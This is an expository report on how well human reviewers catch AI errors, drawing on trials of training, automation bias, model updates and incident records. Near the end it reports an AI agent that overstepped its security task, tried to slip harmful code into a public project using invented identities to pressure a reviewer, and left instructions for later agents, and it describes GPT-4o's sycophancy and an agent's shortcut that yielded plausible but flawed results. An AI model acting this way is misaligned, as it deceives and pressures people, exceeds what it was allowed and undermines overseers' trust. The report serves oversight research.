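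In statistics and machine learning, participants made the opposite mistake and expected the model to fail where it usually succeeded. The lessons had warned about mathematical questions that involve calculation, and participants apparently extended that warning to both subjects. A reviewer who made this mistake would raise false alarms, while one who made the first would let errors through.

Here, transfer was harmful, since learning one pattern made people worse at judging subjects that only sounded related. In the airport experiments, practice on some threats helped screeners find others of similar shape, or at worst did not help. The counts are small (about 25 predictions per round for moral scenarios), and Stringham and colleagues worked out their explanation afterwards from the answers. If their explanation is right, trainers should also teach where a pattern stops applying, using cases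 that seem to fit but don't.

Describing a model's strengths to people may be riskier than describing its weaknesses, because overgeneralising a strength leads them to stop checking, whereas overgeneralising a weakness wastes their time on needless checks. Stringham and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of lesson, so this is a guess.

### Why the two measures disagree

The same descriptions did not improve people's exam answers but seemed to help them predict when the model would fail. Both results can be true, because people can know that a model is unreliable on a question without knowing the answer themselves.

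An error pattern can be well worth knowing about and still be a bad reason for an amateur to overrule the model. If a pattern has an error ratio of r, the model gets 1 ÷ (1 + r) of the questions in it right, which is 67% at the threshold of 0.5. People working alone in the 2023 experiment got 52.8% of the exam questions right. Someone of that ability who obeyed the rule "do not use the AI for this subject" would get about 53% right instead of 67%. They would gain by ignoring the model only if the error ratio were above about 0.9.

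With traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate overall but had different weaknesses, so knowing when to rely on each could raise accuracy above what either achieved alone.

The better measure depends on what reviewers can do when they doubt an AI's output. If they must produce the right answer themselves, the combined accuracy of the person and the AI matters most. If they can look up a source or pass the case to a specialist, recognising a likely failure is useful even when they could not have solved the problem. A caseworker who suspects a summary is wrong can check the transcript, so Stringham and colleagues' measure suits that job better than exam marks do.

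A single accuracy score combines the failures and the successes that people foresaw, so an organisation using this measure would need to report hit rates and false-alarm rates separately.

### Predicting a failure and spotting an error

Neither measure tests whether someone can recognise that a finished output is wrong. In the prediction task, people judge a question without seeing the model's answer, whereas a reviewer has the answer to examine. A reviewer can use patterns in the inputs to decide which answers to suspect, but not to determine which of those answers are wrong.

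In the invented example, 30 of the 60 summaries with unfamiliar dates were faulty. A reviewer who knows the pattern perfectly will suspect all 60. Unless they can also recognise a wrongly converted date or check it against the transcript, they can't tell the faulty summaries from the sound ones, and their d' within the group is zero. Conversely, a reviewer may recognise a garbled date at once without knowing when to expect one.

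Predicting failures still helps overseers decide which outputs to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test by hand. Some then proposed using the AI's known weaknesses to choose a smaller set, and expected it to do worst on unusual answers and on tests with no points or full points. A record of the system's actual errors could confirm or correct these guesses.

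The reviewer then has to run a check that would expose the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI coding agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. Telling them that the agent makes mistakes would probably have led them to run more of the same tests, when they needed to know which test would expose the defect.

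Training on finished outputs is closer to what reviewers need, and some of the best evidence for it comes from work on images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) taught 32 American intelligence analysts to tell AI-generated images from photographs. In a 30-minute session, an expert showed them 50 generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out signs such as malformed hands, impossible shadows and garbled lettering. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 different ones afterwards.

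The analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to 81%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points, so the analysts mistook fewer of them for generated images. The gain on generated images works out at only about 4 points. Earlier training had tended to do the opposite. In one experiment that Kamali and colleagues cite, people became nearly 20 points better at spotting artificial faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. The analysts' session included warnings not to rely too much on any single sign, which may have helped.

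Half of the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot explain the result. But all of the analysts had the training, so some of the improvement could have come from practice on the first 40 images. The researchers also did not test whether the analysts got better at noticing signs the training had not covered.

Examples seem to matter in this kind of training. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which a written checklist of visual signs, without pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement. But unlike the errors in a generated image, an invented citation often can't be spotted just by looking at it.

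Explaining how a system works does not replace showing people how it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it worked. Those who received the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the assistant made people overconfident. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite effect, so the finding may not be robust.

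The practice step also depends on telling learners the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five difficult questions with a language model that was always right, always wrong or right half of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong model 48% of the time and the always-right model 38% of the time. The researchers chose questions that people answered about as well as a coin toss, so participants had little knowledge to judge the advice by.

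## Trials with professionals who had general training in AI

AI literacy courses explain how AI systems work, what they tend to get wrong and how to question their answers. They are easier to organise than lessons on one model's error patterns, because nobody has to collect the model's errors first and the same course can serve every department. If a general course protected reviewers well enough from wrong advice, organisations could skip the model-specific lessons.

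### Trained physicians given flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; published in NEJM AI in 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

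| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The reasoning score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

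These averages understate the harm from the planted errors, because both groups had sound advice for the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, these errors lowered the share of correct top diagnoses from about 90% to about 62% in the cases where they appeared. Using ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of the physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

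Trained physicians therefore remain vulnerable to bad advice. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or far more, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped.

The same gap weakens research that seems to favour training. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed similar cases. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources. Both groups had received AI training, so the difference measures the benefit of having the model and doesn't test the researchers' conclusion that physicians need AI education.

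This result is hard to compare with that of a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. That trial did not test training, and access to GPT-4 raised physicians' median score only from 74% to 76%. Physicians without a model scored far higher in that trial than in the Pakistani one, so the cases, grading or participants must have differed, and there was less room for improvement.

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a before-and-after study of a course for general practitioners and internists, gives a practical reason for having no untrained comparison group. The researchers expected that few physicians would take long tests twice without getting a course in return. Promising the untrained group the course afterwards might solve this problem.

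### Short lessons on AI's limitations

Some studies of shorter lessons do have an untrained group, although their participants are mostly pupils and students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, recruited 36 pupils in their final year at Estonian schools. All 36 read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen also read about how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. This took them about three and a half minutes longer.

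The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use the answer. Four of the answers were wrong. The group that had read about limitations accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, against 19.1% in the other group, and that difference was statistically significant.

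In signal detection terms, turning down a wrong answer is a hit and turning down a correct one is a false alarm:

| Text | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 44% | 19% | 0.7 |
| Introduction and limitations | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |

The d' values, calculated from group averages, are too uncertain to show that the text made pupils worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they give no sign that it made them better. Pupils who took longer to decide rejected more answers, both wrong and correct, as one would expect if extra thought mainly made them more suspicious.

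After rejecting a wrong answer from ChatGPT, the pupils had to choose from four other options. They chose correctly in 22 of 69 cases (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Many of them probably doubted ChatGPT without having found its mistake.

The pupils who had read about chatbots' limitations did not report learning significantly more about them than the other group did. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known about these limitations. If pupils already know that chatbots make things up, a general warning adds little.

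Other short lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief text reduced reliance on a model's wrong advice. The text told people when to be suspicious by warning them that the model did worse on data unlike its training data. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both excessive and insufficient reliance. These experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

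*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives evidence that a somewhat longer lesson helps. Of 116 middle-school pupils, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they fail and how to question them. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, these pupils were modestly better at judging whether the model's answers to science questions were correct. They were also about twice as likely to ask follow-up questions (59% against 28%). A workshop that gets people to follow up on doubtful answers could help more than a text that only makes them doubtful.

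Simply urging people to be sceptical seems to help less. Peters and Scharlau tried this in two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to lower it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the work.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting made the model's advice less likely to copy participants' incorrect rankings. Participants' mistakes still appeared in the advice, and Koyuturk and colleagues concluded that such lessons may not be enough.

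People can also mistake learning how to use a model for learning how it fails. Harvard Business School summarises an experiment in which management consultants worked on a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Of those working without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those also given an overview of prompting.

### Medical experience

Expertise in the task gives only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The best-known evidence is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the EDPS recounts. The supposed AI's first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

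An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead specialists too. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If people follow bad advice because they are unsure and the adviser sounds competent, explaining how language models work may not address the cause.

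### An AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether physicians would notice that a whole system was failing, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had to catch errors in individual cases. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI.

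The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants classified 81% of the first ten sounds correctly and 58% of the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said so. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

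Half of the participants gave their own classification before they saw the AI's. These first answers did not become reliably less accurate over the experiment, but the same participants' final answers did. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. On those ten sounds, this group's final answers were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

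These participants had often heard the sound correctly, so more practice at recognising heart murmurs would not have solved the problem. They seem to have doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in its advice. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made people question their own judgement. Nobody told participants which classifications were right, so they had no independent way to tell whether they or the AI had got worse.

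A real system would rarely drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline could be harder to notice. A physician with a patient in the room would also have other information to rely on. The participants had received no special training in overseeing the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues say future studies should test such training.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy for automation bias is to ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's answer. Seeing the answer can pull their judgement towards it, so they should judge more independently if they have already committed to a view. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend the practice for this reason and because it leaves a record that auditors can examine.

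Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's helps people keep to it only if they have a reason to stand by it. Doing so did not help in the heart-sound experiment. On the last ten sounds, the group that committed first did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer first (52% against 65%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Across all four blocks, the two groups performed about equally well.

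The order in which the clinician and the AI gave their opinions made little difference when the AI was useful. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI that gave its opinion before or after theirs and then compared the two opinions. They report 85% accuracy when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% for clinicians using traditional resources.

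The AI's answers were less independent when it answered after the clinician, even though the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses fully matched the clinician's first three in 48% of the cases where it answered second, compared with 3% where it answered first. An AI's agreement is weak evidence that a reviewer is right if the AI has read the reviewer's notes, so reviewers who commit first should record their view where the AI can't see it.

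Recording a view first may still be worthwhile. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could keep diagnostic skills in use, though it would take more time per case.

### Telling reviewers which cases to doubt

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the 20-hour course, tested a way of directing physicians' attention. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied these ratings.

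The physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone in the trial had been through AI training, so the information gave them something the training had not. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it varied from case to case while the benchmark figure stayed the same.

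The traffic light's accuracy depends on the models behind it. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models approve a wrong diagnosis, the physician sees a reassuring light beside it, which could be worse than seeing no light.

### Better training or different work

These results have intensified a dispute about what to do when reviewers miss errors. Some people favour better training, while others would change the system and the job so that less depends on what a reviewer notices.

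Mitchell and colleagues argue for redesign, with AI agents in mind. They say developers and employers leave almost the whole burden of oversight to users without giving them the means to handle it. They add that prolonged use of AI weakens the attention and expertise that oversight requires. In their words, "Oversight degrades the overseer." Training therefore depends on abilities that the job weakens. Breaks, job rotation, planted errors and later audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the moment of decision, so they can still work when that judgement is poor.

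The evidence for lasting damage to skills is thin. Sánchez found one direct study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

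The heart-sound experiment gives a stronger argument for redesign. Few participants noticed the AI's decline, but checking its answers against confirmed diagnoses and counting the errors would have revealed it. The AI made four errors in its second ten cases, and a system that is really 96% accurate has less than a one-in-2,000 chance of making four or more in ten. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to monitor performance across many patients, since they are better placed to do so than a physician under time pressure.

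Supporters of training can reply that these trials tested the wrong kind of training. A course on what language models are and how to question them is closer to a warning than to practice. In the Berlin simulator experiments, people who had experienced a failure caught more failures of the same kind than people who had only been warned. The medical article *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause to reconsider whenever the AI contradicts the clinician's bedside findings.

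They can also point out that most redesigns still end with a human decision. An agent might have to ask a manager before it makes a payment, but that achieves little if the manager cannot see what is wrong with the payment. Changing the system instead of the person can also fail, as it did in the heart-sound experiment, where people had to record their own view first.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues include training among their remedies, particularly on which kinds of error to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output, but they object to relying on it alone. The argument for redesign is stronger for failures that show only across many cases. When an error is visible in a single output, somebody still has to recognise it or build a checker that does.

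### Practice on the errors that come later

None of these trials compared professionals who had practised on the planted types of error with professionals who had not. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken the same course, the radiologists had no special training, and the participants in the heart-sound experiment learned about the AI's accuracy but did not practise on its failures. The trials therefore show that professionals with general training still miss many errors, but not whether specific training would do better. Researchers have tested lessons on a model's specific error patterns, but mostly with volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks.

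A trial could settle more of this by giving all physicians the general course and then dividing them into two groups. One would practise, with feedback, on recommendations that leave out a dangerous diagnosis, and the other on recommendations that misread a test result. Both would then review cases containing both types of error and many sound recommendations. If each group caught more of the type it had practised on, without rejecting more sound recommendations, the trial would show that specific practice helps. If both groups did equally well on both types, a third group with only the general course would be needed to tell whether practice on one type had helped with the other or had no effect.

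Such a trial would also need a lower rate of AI errors than usual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and the error rates in these experiments are artificial too. Physicians who received planted errors got wrong advice in half of their cases, and the advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a physician who catches most planted errors in a trial may catch a much smaller share in a clinic where the AI is wrong in one case in fifty.

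## Records from deployment: why one briefing at launch goes out of date

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours, and the researchers decided how the AI would fail. In a workplace, a system may stay in use for years while its developer replaces the model, users discover new faults and reviewers forget what they learned. Evidence about these changes comes mainly from accident investigations, companies' accounts of their own mistakes, and fieldwork.

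A record of this kind can show a gap in overseers' knowledge, such as a failure that somebody else had already documented but they had never heard of. It can't show how common such gaps are, because few people investigate a launch that goes well. It also can't show that training would have closed the gap, because no comparable group had the training and then faced the same events.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed in April 2025

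On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

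The update had done well in the checks before launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge how it behaved. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on sessions. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.

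These testers had very probably heard of sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's written rules for its models, which the testers knew well, explicitly discourage it. The testers were closer to reviewers who have only been warned about a failure than to reviewers who know nothing of it. OpenAI does not say whether anyone had shown them sycophantic conversations or asked them to look for the problem.

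The testers apparently sensed a failure that they could not name, which fits the weak form of the thesis better than the strong form. But their unease is poor evidence that they could detect the failure reliably. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it does not report how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

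Recognition was only part of the problem, since OpenAI's managers knew about the testers' doubts, weighed them against the favourable numbers and launched anyway. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI put the results of automated tests and user trials above the judgement of its own people.

Practice on examples might still have helped the testers report something more definite than "slightly off", which gives a manager little to act on. For example, a colleague could check a report that the model praised a reckless plan in six conversations out of ten. This case doesn't show whether such a report would have stopped the launch. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing behavioural problems to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It did not announce new training for its testers.

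Organisations that used ChatGPT had even less information. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes contained too little detail. An employer that had briefed its reviewers in March would have had no reason to brief them again on 25 April. OpenAI has since promised to announce even small updates and to list their known limitations. But a list published on 24 April would not have mentioned sycophancy, because OpenAI did not yet know the update had increased it.

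### The warning from Davis-Besse

At Three Mile Island, by contrast, several people had identified the failure long before the accident. Nuclear plant operators, like AI reviewers, supervise an automated system through what it displays. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Pennsylvania plant opened to release pressure, as it should, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it.

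Pressure in the reactor's cooling system fell, while the water level in one tank, the pressurizer, rose. The operators took the rising level to mean that the system was full, and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. For more than two hours they did not recognise that the reactor was losing coolant. Much of its fuel was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The final report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concludes that if the operators had left the emergency water on, the fuel would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

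Operators had made the same mistake 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency water. The consequences were slight because the plant was running at only 9% power and somebody closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island.

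At least four people tried to raise the alarm, as the President's Commission established:

- A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company, 13 months before the accident, to send operators clear instructions. An internal memorandum warned that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel.
- An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error.
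- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, analysed how operators might respond to a rising level with falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received the analysis in April 1978 and took nine months to reply.
- An NRC inspector pressed the matter within the agency for about five months without result, then took it directly to two of the agency's commissioners. They met one week before the accident.

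Before the accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. The manufacturer did not tell its customers or stress the problem in its training courses, and the failures led to no new instructions for the operators at Three Mile Island.

The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse event, but filed it under "valve malfunction" and left out that operators had interrupted the emergency water. A maintenance engineer could have learned from this notice that the valves stick, but it omitted what an operator needed to learn the more useful lesson that a rising water level does not prove the system is full. Computer-written descriptions of a language model's errors can mislead people in the same way.

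Formal qualifications did not reveal the gap. The training at Three Mile Island met the regulator's standard, and candidates there scored above the national average in their licensing exams. Extra practice on the existing simulator would not have revealed the problem either, because the simulator could not show a rising level and falling pressure at the same time. The people who designed the exam and the simulator had overlooked this combination.

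The operators' mistake was the opposite of automation bias. They overrode a safety system that was working correctly, so a general reminder to be sceptical of the machinery might have made matters worse. Derivan argues that they followed their training. The President's Commission similarly found that the written procedures could be read as recommending the wrong actions.

The commissioners, whose investigation took over 150 formal depositions, thought that the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident if somebody had acted on it. That is stronger evidence than most records provide, but the commissioners were judging one night at one plant with hindsight. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and a light wrongly suggested that the valve had closed. An operator who had read a clear instruction a year earlier might not have remembered it in those conditions.

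### An attempt that a human reviewer stopped

People sometimes catch a kind of AI failure that nobody has shown them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well AI agents could solve a computer security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent went far beyond its task and tried to get harmful code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes. The reviewer recognised the code as a problem and refused it.

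AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way, so probably no one had trained the reviewer on examples of AI agents doing so. But people have long tried to slip harmful code into software, and projects have reviewers partly for that reason. Ordinary caution may have been enough because the behaviour was familiar from humans. An agent that failed in a way no human attacker would might have been harder to stop.

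AISI went through all 122 runs of the test, so it knows that the agents attempted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. Most organisations know only what their reviewers reported. But one refusal is not enough to estimate how often reviewers catch such actions, and AISI thinks that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What reviewers of agents need to know

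Fieldwork can show in more detail why an agent's errors are easy to miss. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork done for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists there test whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks by methods other scientists would accept.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the right answer to pass. The scientists found only by examining its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, but a less typical one would have produced a wrong answer.

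Another error comes from how programming languages number the items in a list. Python starts at 0 and MATLAB at 1, so if an agent moves data from one to the other without adjusting, every label shifts by one video frame. The program runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible, but the label "leg on the ground" may now fall on a frame where the leg is in the air.

The lead researcher had a quick check for whether such an analysis made sense. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. But the lines can still alternate when the labels are off by one frame, so a reviewer who relied on this check alone would miss that error. Each failure needs its own check, as the Berlin experiments with missed alarms and false diagnoses also suggested.

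Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A reviewer who has to find a shortcut the agents took in such a log needs to know roughly where to look.

Passi and Singh list four things reviewers need: knowledge of the agent's abilities, limits and typical failures; a sufficient view of what it is doing; the ability to restrict it; and the ability to step in in time to prevent damage. Developers tend to concentrate on the last, since adding a pause button is easier than explaining when to use it.

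A deployment briefing could cover some of what overseers need to know, such as the agent's tendency to take shortcuts, and the fly case would make a good example. Much of the rest comes with experience. Passi and Singh suggest that people who repeatedly work out why an agent finished only part of a task get a more realistic idea of where it is likely to fail. They did not test this, and their examples come from one laboratory whose members were looking for failures. The scientists also had correct answers to check the agents' results against, which reviewers usually lack.

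### When the model changes

Even a thorough briefing can go out of date. The developer may replace the model, somebody may discover a failure that the briefing left out, reviewers may forget what they learned, or the signs they learned to look for may disappear.

Replacing a model can change its failures considerably, even when the new one comes from the same company. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures what they do when they don't produce the right answer. Its hallucination rate is defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026):

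hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct

The denominator includes questions that the model declined to answer or answered only in part, so a high rate means that the model tends to guess when it lacks the correct answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The newer model's accuracy was also 4 percentage points higher.

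Suppose the older model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly and the newer one answers 54 (the four-point gap is real, but the totals are hypothetical). The older model gives about 46 wrong answers and does not fully answer 4 questions, while the newer one gives about 23 wrong answers and does not fully answer 23. Reviewers who had learned that the system hardly ever admits ignorance would now see about half as many invented facts and many more questions without a full answer. That is an improvement, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

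But Artificial Analysis also found that the new model scored lower than its predecessor on a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and took about half as many steps on them. Reviewers who had been told only to expect fewer errors would have been misinformed about some kinds of work.

Differences between companies are larger still. On a revised set of questions introduced in October 2026, Artificial Analysis lists a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads in accuracy, with 79% of its answers correct. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. That works out at a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The model that knows the most can thus be much more inclined to guess than one that knows less. (The change of questions means that these rates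 are not directly comparable with those from September.)

AISI's records suggest that agents' conduct also varies between models. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions that later agents found and used. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models advanced.

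### Why a more accurate model can let more errors through

A better model can make the system and its reviewer perform worse together. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people repeatedly decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation. The AI's errors followed a pattern that participants could learn from feedback. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. When the new AI made errors in cases that the old one had got right, the participants did worse than before.

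Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

In an invented example, a system writes 100 summaries, and the old model gets 80 of them right. The reviewer knows where the 20 errors tend to occur and catches 80% of the errors there. The reviewer checks less in places that have always been reliable, and catches only 10% of the errors in them. Two different updates each raise the number of correct summaries to 85.

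| | Old model | Update that keeps the old strengths | Update that loses some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | – | 100% | 87.5% |
| Errors where the reviewer expects them | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Errors where the reviewer does not | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Both updates are equally accurate, but with the second one the reviewer misses 10 errors instead of 4. An organisation that looked only at the model's accuracy would expect its results to improve.

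Participants in the 2019 experiment received feedback, so they could learn the new error pattern. A reviewer who never hears which outputs were wrong might go on trusting the AI in the wrong cases indefinitely, and may not even realise that anything has changed. Few of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI had become less reliable, even though its reliability fell much further than it would after a normal update. However, the 2019 experiment used a simple simulated AI with a tidy error pattern, so the size of the effect with a language model is unknown.

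### When failures come to light after launch

A briefing can also become incomplete without any change to the system, because people can discover a failure long after it began. After the incident in July 2026, AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed.

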